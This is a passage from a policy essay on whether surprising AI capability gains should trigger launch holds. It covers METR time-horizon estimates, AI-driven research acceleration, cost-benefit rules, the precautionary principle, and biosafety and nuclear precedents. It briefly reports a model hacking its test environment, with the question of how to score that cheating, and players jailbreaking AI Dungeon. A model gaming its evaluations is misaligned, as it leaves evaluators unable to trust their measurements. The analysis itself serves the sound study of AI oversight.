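| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. GPT-5's horizon in METR's January figures was 214 minutes, so Sol's gain over GPT-5 was roughly 3-fold, 20-fold or 76-fold, depending on the estimate. Counting cheating as failure seems right if the question is whether Sol can do the work. But finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and a regulator worried about hacking would want to know about it.

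METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to deal with a bad measurement, but if a rule is meant to detect departures from the trend, it is circular to use the trend as evidence that a model hasn't departed from it.

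METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and a tenfold gain cannot be calculated from a result of zero.

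An error that scales every time horizon equally does not change the ratio between any two of them. If METR had overestimated all its human times by half, for example, every horizon would be too long by half, but the ratios would be correct. This kind of error therefore affects a change-based trigger less than a level-based one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

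Equal ratios, even if correctly measured, may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI from which of 26 models had solved them. They then compared this difficulty with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve relating difficulty to human time predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did. Frontier models have passed this flat stretch, but nobody can rule out another among tasks that take people several weeks.

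In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the length of real-work tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after some adjustments, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. That part would cancel out when a gain is measured as a ratio. But Naam also finds that task length in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's extrapolated trend, so a rule based on real work would be triggered later, or not at all.

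### Doubling the pace of research

A rule can also apply to the rate of progress. A horizon that keeps doubling every 89 days will repeatedly trigger a tenfold rule, but never one that requires progress to become twice as fast. Anthropic uses a criterion of this kind for AI research, a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The worry is that if models help build better models faster, everyone has less time to prepare for what comes next.

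Applying this criterion requires measuring the pace of progress, choosing an earlier period to compare it with, and working out how much of the difference AI caused. METR attempted all three at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also allows for the index being a poor guide, was that progress had sped up about twofold, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its range as 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about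 80% of it to AI.

On those central figures, Anthropic falls just short of a doubling. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. A doubling from AI alone would require a total acceleration of 2.25, which is well inside METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report and Anthropic's policy differently. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she writes that the company appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold already.

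The estimate has risen quickly. Anthropic reported at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in September and then 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 by adding models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders therefore can't check this criterion without internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic withheld the details because they might help other developers go faster.

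The cause is also uncertain. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leading models, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This casts doubt on the 80%, though it doesn't quite contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also warns that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, could exaggerate the real improvement.

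Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which would satisfy a tenfold rule. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as one person does. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate, from 23% to 46%, on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's own capability index grew by 16.4 points a year, only about 1.2 times the 14 points that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier. So agents can become twice as successful at research tasks while models improve at nearly the same rate as before.

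### Whether a ratio can stand in for danger

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are a good example of a huge gain in a harmless skill. A model's ability to solve small puzzle games with fixed rules hurts nobody, and most people would find it absurd to hold back a model because of a sixtyfold gain in that skill.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose a model has 150 of the 200 skills on a cybersecurity test, and its successor has 151. The extra skill is the only one the old model still needed to break into a defended network. Successes rose by less than 1% and failures fell by 2%, so neither ratio would attract attention, although the new model can now do something dangerous. Measuring break-ins would show an infinite gain from zero, but a developer who knows that break-ins are the danger can set a level-based trigger for them, which makes the ratio unnecessary.

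Ratios also exaggerate changes in very small risks. Suppose a successful attack would cause $10 billion in damage. If a model raises the chance of success from 0.001% to 0.01%, the risk is ten times as great, but the expected loss grows by only $900,000. An increase from 20% to 40% doubles the risk and adds $2 billion to the expected loss.

The better argument for ratios is that nobody can list every dangerous skill, and a large gain on a harmless test may reveal a general improvement. ARC Prize designed its games to test exploration, planning and the ability to model an unfamiliar environment, all of which would help a hacker. When Astra could run code, it wrote its own search programs and planners for each game. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI places a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One family of models is weak evidence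 that progress in games and hacking go together, but it is some reason to test a model for dangerous skills after a large gain in a harmless one.

Evaluators already treat small gains as evidence of low risk. METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because its time horizon was on trend. This argument depended on METR's conclusion in an earlier evaluation that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous, and on there being no risky change in the model's design, its training incentives or what it had access to.

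If small gains are reassuring only because an earlier model was comfortably safe, then the size of that safety buffer should determine the multiple. Suppose evaluators have cleared a model with a 12-hour horizon and think danger begins at around 60 hours. A fivefold gain would reach that level, but a tenfold rule would not apply until the horizon reached 120 hours.

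## The argument for restricting what comes as a surprise

Suppose outside testers confirm that the machine-code reader scores 71, and that its developer had registered a forecast of 10 to 20. The launch is three weeks away, and the model still fails whenever anyone asks it to break into a network. A supporter of a hold might argue as follows.

1. Developers design their tests and safeguards for the abilities they expect a model to have.
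2. A surprise or a jump shows that those expectations were wrong.
3. Some of the harm that an unexpected ability could cause would be impossible to undo.
4. A hold gives the developer time to find out what the model can do and to repair the safeguards.
5. Therefore a surprise justifies a hold, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. They could all be true of a model even if the losses from delaying it would far outweigh the harm it might do, so the argument also needs a premise about those losses. Some of the existing premises are also weaker than they seem.

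### Which expectations were wrong

Developers mostly test for what they expect. AI Dungeon, a video game, used a version of GPT-3 finetuned for fantasy role-playing. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. Someone who tested it only as a game would have missed this.

Some safeguards, such as security for a model's weights, also protect against abilities that nobody expected. But how much security a developer pays for depends on what it thinks the model can do. Filters and refusal training depend even more on forecasts of the model's abilities.

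A surprise shows that one expectation was wrong, but the decision to launch may not have relied on that expectation. If the developer is confident because the model failed every attempted break-in, that confidence doesn't depend on the forecast about machine code. But suppose the developer had also skipped an expensive exercise, two weeks of attacks on a replica of a real company's network, because it thought a model that could barely read machine code would get nowhere. The score of 71 removes that reason, so the developer should now run the exercise, whether or not anyone believes the model is dangerous. This argument is narrower than the original one but much harder to dispute.

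Critics also object that surprising abilities are often harmless, like skill at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, while expected ones may be catastrophic. Supporters can accept both points if they use surprise in addition to triggers based on capability level. Even then, surprise is a reason to suspect danger only if models with surprising abilities are more likely than others to be dangerous.

### Surprise as evidence of danger

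Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that 80% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones surprise their developers. Out of 10,000 models, 160 of the 200 dangerous ones and 3,920 of the 9,800 harmless ones would be surprising. About 4% of the surprising models (160 of 4,080) would be dangerous.

The surprise has doubled the probability of danger, but the model is still 96% likely to be harmless. What matters is how much more often surprises occur in dangerous models than in harmless ones:

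odds of danger after a surprise = odds before × (rate in dangerous models / rate in harmless models)

A regulator can make a surprise stronger evidence by defining "surprise" more narrowly. The rates below are also invented, and each row starts from the same 2%.

| What counts as a surprise | Rate in dangerous models | Rate in harmless models | Chance of danger after a surprise | Chance of danger without one |
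|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed forecast | 80% | 40% | 4% | 0.7% |
| A missed forecast on a security test | 60% | 10% | 11% | 0.9% |
| A very large miss on a security test | 20% | 1% | 29% | 1.6% |

The narrowest definition gives the strongest evidence, but it misses four out of five dangerous models. Nobody knows how often harmless or dangerous models actually surprise people. A few years of registered forecasts would show the rate for harmless models, but there are probably too few dangerous ones to measure theirs. There is a little evidence that surprises are more common where the danger is greater, because some forecasters were too cautious about cybersecurity and weapons in 2025.

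A surprise can also weaken other evidence. The machine-code reader failed to break into anything, which should be reassuring. If a dangerous model would fail this test only 30% of the time, and a harmless one always would, the failure lowers the probability of danger from 4% to 1.2%. But the testers' poor forecast may mean that they don't know how to elicit the model's abilities. If a dangerous model would fail their test 70% of the time, the probability falls only to 2.8%. The best reason to treat the surprise as evidence is therefore that it makes reassuring test results less trustworthy.

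### When a hold is worth its cost

The missing premise about costs can be written as a rule. Impose a hold when

probability of harm × share of it the hold would prevent × size of the harm > cost of the delay

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine-code reader has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The probability of harm is then 0.4%, and the expected harm is $400 million. If the dangerous ability exists and testers haven't found it yet, each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding it. Once they find it, the developer can prevent the harm. Each week of delay costs $20 million in lost benefits.

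The developer can test for three weeks before the launch without delaying it. A hold would begin in the fourth week of testing, and its first week would prevent an expected $29 million of harm. The fourth week of the hold would prevent $21 million and the fifth $19 million, which is less than the week would cost. The developer should therefore hold the model for four weeks, which would prevent $100 million of expected harm, about 25% of the total, and cost $80 million.

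If the model had matched its forecasts, its chance of being dangerous would have been 0.7%, and the first week of a hold would have been worth only about $5 million. Without the surprise, the model in this example would have launched on time instead of being held.

The surprise doesn't justify a ban. If the model would otherwise be useful for two years, banning it would cost about $2.1 billion, over five times the expected harm, so the ban would fail the rule even if it prevented all the harm. But if the surprise were the very large miss in the table, with a 29% chance of danger, the expected harm would be $2.9 billion. A ban could then pass, provided no cheaper measure removed the danger.

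The result is sensitive to the size of the harm. If the catastrophe cost $10 billion, every benefit would be a tenth as large, and even the four-week hold would not be worth its cost. The probability is even harder to estimate, but a regulator may not need an exact figure. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulating under uncertainty, describes breakeven analysis, which asks whether a measure is worth its cost throughout the plausible range. The four-week hold breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.32%. If evaluators agree that the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, the hold is worth its cost throughout that range. If they can only say that it is between 0.05% and 5%, this method can't determine whether the hold is worthwhile.

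Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, treats the choice as a problem of detecting a signal in noise. Applied to a surprise, his condition for stopping a model is

rate in dangerous models / rate in harmless models > (share harmless / share dangerous) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of missing a dangerous model)

If 2% of models are dangerous, harmless ones are 49 times as common. A surprise that is twice as common in dangerous models as in harmless ones then justifies stopping a model only if missing a dangerous model does more than 24.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. If the surprise is twenty times as common in dangerous models, the threshold falls to about 2.5 times.

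In Kaivanto's model, a regulator should stop an innovation without waiting for more evidence if the expected loss from wrongly allowing it is large enough compared with the expected loss from wrongly stopping it. If wrongly stopping it is sufficiently worse, the regulator should allow it without waiting. In between, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. A surprise can therefore change the decision only when neither mistake is far worse than the other. Someone who thinks that any new frontier model has a serious chance of causing human extinction has reason to hold back even a model that scored exactly as forecast.

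### Why a hold may achieve little

The calculation assumed that testers learn something each week, but they may not. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulation based on managing risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can know beforehand. She considers some harm inevitable as society learns about new applications, and prefers rules for specific uses to generic ones. If she is right, a hold may keep the developer from seeing what people do with the model, which is its best source of information.

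This objection is strong against a hold with no plan, and strongest when nobody can say what to look for. Four weeks of searching for an unnamed ability might find nothing, and another four weeks would be no more likely to succeed. The objection is weaker when the surprise raises a question that testers can answer, such as whether the model can use its ability to read machine code to find and exploit a flaw.

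Rivals can also reduce the benefit of a hold. If another company launches a model with the same dangerous ability during the hold, attackers can use that one instead. The hold would then prevent little harm unless the developer shared its findings so that the rival could fix its model and defenders could protect their systems. The developer also loses any customer who switches to the rival, while society loses only whatever made the held model better. A company and a regulator could therefore apply the same rule honestly and reach opposite decisions.

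A hold on release also leaves the risks of internal use and theft. If these account for a fifth of the expected harm and the hold reduces neither, it would prevent 20% of the total harm instead of 25%. That would be worth $80 million, the same as the cost of the delay.

Delay may itself cause harm. If security engineers have to wait four weeks for the machine-code reader, criminals have four more weeks to exploit the flaws it would have helped the engineers find. Under the rule, this harm counts against delay, but people who think of a hold as the safe choice tend to forget it.

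### The precautionary principle

Many people would defend the hold by appealing to the precautionary principle, which German environmental policy adopted in the 1970s. Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions of it. The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't mention costs, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

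Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to AI. They regard it as a general principle of international law and argue that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. Their argument supports regulating AI in general, whether or not a particular model surprises anyone.

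The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong version, objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids everything. Releasing the machine-code reader might help criminals, and holding it back might leave software open to attack, so someone who took the strong version literally could do neither.

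Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. A new AI ability may therefore alarm people simply because it is new, and a rule triggered by surprise could turn this bias into law.

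A more limited principle avoids the paralysis. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one version for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Under the first, regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. In the example, the premium is $80 million, which buys the chance to decide about the launch four weeks later with better evidence.

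The value of keeping the option open depends on how the developer plans to release the model. If it plans to publish the weights, the option has considerable value, because it can never recall them. If it plans to host the model itself, it can withdraw access later, although it can't undo a break-in that has already happened. Waiting may also cause irreversible harm. If criminals destroy a hospital's records during the hold by exploiting a flaw that the model would have helped the hospital's engineers find, releasing the model afterwards won't restore the records.

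For catastrophic harms, some people recommend maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to this approach. *‘We simply do not know’* examines the conditions that the philosopher John Rawls attached to maximin, which Stephen Gardiner later applied to regulation. The conditions are that nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

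*‘We simply do not know’* points out that the condition about gains is hard to meet, since eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. This is a good reason to reject maximin as an argument for a ban. A four-week hold gives up much less, so it could meet the condition when a ban doesn't. But if the trigger fired for many models, the losses would add up. The essay describes a hypothetical society that spends so much on eliminating hazards of unknown probability that it has nothing left to address serious harms that are 90% likely.

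The essay also distinguishes uncertainty, where people can name the outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they can't name the outcomes either. Maximin needs a list of worst cases to compare. If a model's training loss has fallen to 0.68 and nobody knows what it has learned, a regulator can only imagine a worst case, and a vivid enough one would justify almost any restriction. The essay notes that two standard examples of technologies suited to maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Even so, it considers strong precautions reasonable when a catastrophe is genuinely possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

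### Who has to prove what

The decision will often depend on who has to prove their case and how certain they have to be. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that under almost every version of the precautionary principle, innovation is "guilty until proven innocent". Kaivanto describes an extreme version that forbids a potentially harmful activity until scientific evidence shows that the harm will not occur. Read literally, this requires 100% certainty, which is stricter than the criminal standard. He puts that standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, somewhere above 99%.

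In the invented example, a model that matched its forecasts has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, and the machine-code reader has a 4% chance. If the developer has to be 99% sure that its model is safe, it can launch the first but not the second. If a regulator can stop a launch only by showing that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the developer can launch both. It could even launch the model with the very large miss on a security test, which has a 29% chance of being dangerous.

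Other industries set far stricter limits. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. No AI developer can estimate its risks with anything like this precision. A regulator that required developers to prove they met such limits would in effect ban frontier models, whether or not their capabilities came as a surprise.

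A surprise seems a better reason to make the developer explain what happened than to make it prove the model is safe. The developer has the weights, the training records and the staff, while its critics usually have none of these. It could be required to repeat the surprising result, look for where the skill came from, run any tests it skipped because of the bad forecast, and submit new forecasts for related skills. Outsiders would have to check the work, since the developer wants to launch. After a fixed period, the burden could pass to the regulator, who would need new evidence to extend the restriction. Otherwise, a developer that couldn't explain a harmless skill might have to keep the model off the market forever.

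### A hold, a limited release or more testing

A hold can pass the decision rule and still be a poor choice if a cheaper option would prevent nearly as much harm. Kaivanto makes the related point that the cost of intervening by mistake depends on the intervention, so regulators have to compare specific candidates. The developer has at least four options for the four weeks after the planned launch. The amounts are invented, and each option starts from the same $400 million of expected harm.

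| Option | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on time and keep testing | $40 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| Launch with machine-code requests blocked | $48 million | $10 million | $38 million |
| Release only to vetted security firms | $92 million | $50 million | $42 million |
| Hold the model completely | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |

All four options are better than launching without further precautions, and the complete hold has the smallest net benefit. A limited release does best here because the people who would benefit most from the machine-code skill can use it, and because the developer learns from real use, as Howell recommends. Kaivanto sees a similar advantage in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products for a limited time and on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision. He thinks they suit particular applications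 of a general-purpose model but not the model itself.

These differences are small, and other assumptions would change the order. If jailbreaks defeated the block on machine-code requests within a day, the block would prevent almost nothing. If the developer meant to publish the weights, testing after launch would be much less useful, because nobody could withdraw the model if testers found a problem. A limited release also requires some idea of who would use the new skill well. Security firms are the obvious choice for machine code, but the developer would have no basis for choosing users for an ability that nobody had identified. In that case, a complete hold would be justified only if testers had a realistic chance of identifying the ability before the hold ended.

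## Precedents from genetics, nuclear power, aviation and export control

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment with recombinant DNA until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). Researchers had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and the result could multiply inside bacteria. The biologists acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

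They also wrote that nobody could completely predict the biological properties of the new molecules. This was true of every recombinant molecule, but they treated unpredictability alone as grounds for care and asked for a halt only where they could also describe how harm might happen. The first type of experiment on their list would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria lacked. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. Both had a plausible route to harm, because the usual laboratory bacterium was a strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully.

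The moratorium was voluntary and lasted seven months. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first in the history of science.

### Containment matched to estimated risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They had very little new evidence about the hazards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed to let most of the work proceed, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

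| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that don't ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
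| High | Work that could produce a severe pathogen | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The first two rows describe a rule based on novelty, with nature as the baseline. Scientists could make genetic combinations that already occurred in nature with ordinary precautions, but needed somewhat stronger ones for new combinations. DNA from warm-blooded animals ranked higher because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Researchers could handle a piece of this DNA under lighter rules once they had fully characterised it.

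The conference still deferred a few experiments, including those with toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or large cultures that made harmful products. For the rest, it recommended strict standards at first and looser ones as knowledge improved. Berg and colleagues expected many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than people suspected.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that every permitted experiment had a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria and on carrier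 DNA that did not spread easily. Biologists could test this containment even though they could not measure the hazard it was meant to contain. The middle biological level, EK2, required that no more than one in 100 million of the altered bacteria or their carriers could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions.

### How the guidelines loosened

NIH meant to revise the guidelines at least once a year. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, admits that they needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. He blames NIH's own failure to include a procedure for changing them, as well as the impact statement that environmental law required, two lawsuits (one seeking to stop all recombinant research) and a dozen bills introduced in Congress.

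The guidelines also reflected the wrong expertise. The molecular biologists who wrote them could not rule out that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, would cause an epidemic. They had too little advice from specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely that was.

The first revision, in force from January 1979, exempted many experiments and created a procedure for changing the rest of the rules. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, NIH relaxed containment for K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, in January 1980 and exempted work with it altogether in July 1981. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to simplify them and keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

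By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, knew of no documented hazard to public health from the technique. This remained true after most of the early precautions had ended, which suggests that the original estimates of risk were too high. The precautions might still have prevented an accident while they were in force. Berg and Singer, who had helped bring about the restrictions, still considered them prudent. Fredrickson, despite his complaints about what came later, thought that scientists should respond to the next uncertain risk in the same way.

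Some restrictions outlasted the reasons for them. Berg and Singer complain that agencies judged the technique's products by special criteria because the debate had focused on its novelty. A plant with one precisely known genetic change faced stricter rules than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. In their view, this made regulators tougher on the more predictable product. NIH proposed replacing the guidelines only in August 2026, with a draft policy for all biohazards, including natural pathogens. The draft, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would set the level of oversight by risk and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

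### A dangerous result that nobody intended

In 2001 the immunologists Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported the kind of surprise that scientists at Asilomar had worried about in advance. They were trying to control the mouse plagues that damage Australian crops, using the mousepox virus to carry a vaccine that would make mice infertile. They added the gene for interleukin-4, an immune signalling molecule, hoping for a stronger antibody response. Instead, the altered virus suppressed part of the immune system and killed mice from a strain that naturally resists mousepox, including some that had been vaccinated against it.

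Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the obvious fear was that someone would make the same change to the smallpox virus. Nobody is known to have done so. The result also became, somewhat unfairly, a standard example of an unforeseen danger. The experimenters had not forecast it, but perhaps they could have. Two other Canberra scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued the same year in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* that earlier experiments had pointed to it.

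A review before the experiment would have caught the risk only if the reviewers knew the earlier work and thought to apply it. A rule requiring researchers to stop and report once the mice died would not have depended on that.

### Foresight as a legal test

US policy on pathogen research was first based on the expected results of experiments, and later on their actual results too. In 2011 two teams disclosed that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread between people. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a virus a new or stronger property. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that year, the US government paused new funding for work that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

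Under this standard, an official has to judge what a reasonable expert would expect an experiment to produce, so researchers can't escape the rule by failing to think about the outcome. The official doesn't need proof that the experiment will produce a dangerous virus, but a mere possibility isn't enough. Reasonable experts may disagree about what to expect, and the standard doesn't cover a result that would surprise all of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH resumed funding under a new procedure for reviewing individual projects.

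One grant from this period set a clear numerical limit on viral growth, but NIH and the recipient later disagreed about whether it had been exceeded. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a coronavirus project run by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. As a precaution, it made the researchers agree to stop if any virus they engineered grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain. Mice infected with one of the engineered viruses later became sicker than those infected with the parent. In 2021 NIH told Congress that this result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018, and disputed that they showed faster growth.

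The next version of the policy, from 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never did. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the White House issued Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a revised policy within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

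The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could cause significant negative consequences for society and that also seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

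The first condition covers three cases. "Seek" applies to researchers who intend the result, "substantial risk" to those who can foresee it, and "achieve" to those who neither wanted nor expected it. A researcher whose work may at any time meet the definition must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report an unanticipated result can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal life-science funding.

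The mousepox experiment would probably have met this definition once the mice died. The altered virus was more harmful and could overcome vaccination, two of the seven outcomes. It posed no direct threat to people, but the method might have worked on smallpox, and the policy counts dangerous information among the possible negative consequences.

Under a weaker test, projects need review before they are funded if they have the potential for a listed outcome. This means that relevant experts would generally expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An independent body then advises, within 90 days where practicable, whether the project is in the banned category. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall within the definitions, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations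 each year.

"Non-trivial" is not defined numerically. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria to make reviewers' decisions transparent. The scientists Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff dispute the ban itself, arguing in the *Baltimore Sun* that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight pandemics. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the policy and thinks they confuse ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind. In *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges critics to name one case in which the dangerous kind helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

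The ban applies only to federal money, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all such research would take further legislation. The interim hold has lasted far longer than the moratorium of 1974. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 28 July, nearly fifteen months after the executive order, kept potentially dangerous projects paused until the agency had its own review procedures in place. Experiments could not shorten this pause, because it depended on officials finishing those procedures.

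### Changes to a nuclear plant

Operators of nuclear plants constantly replace pumps and rewrite procedures, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't approve every change in advance. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator compares a proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers have analysed. The operator may go ahead without the NRC's approval unless the change meets one of a list of criteria.

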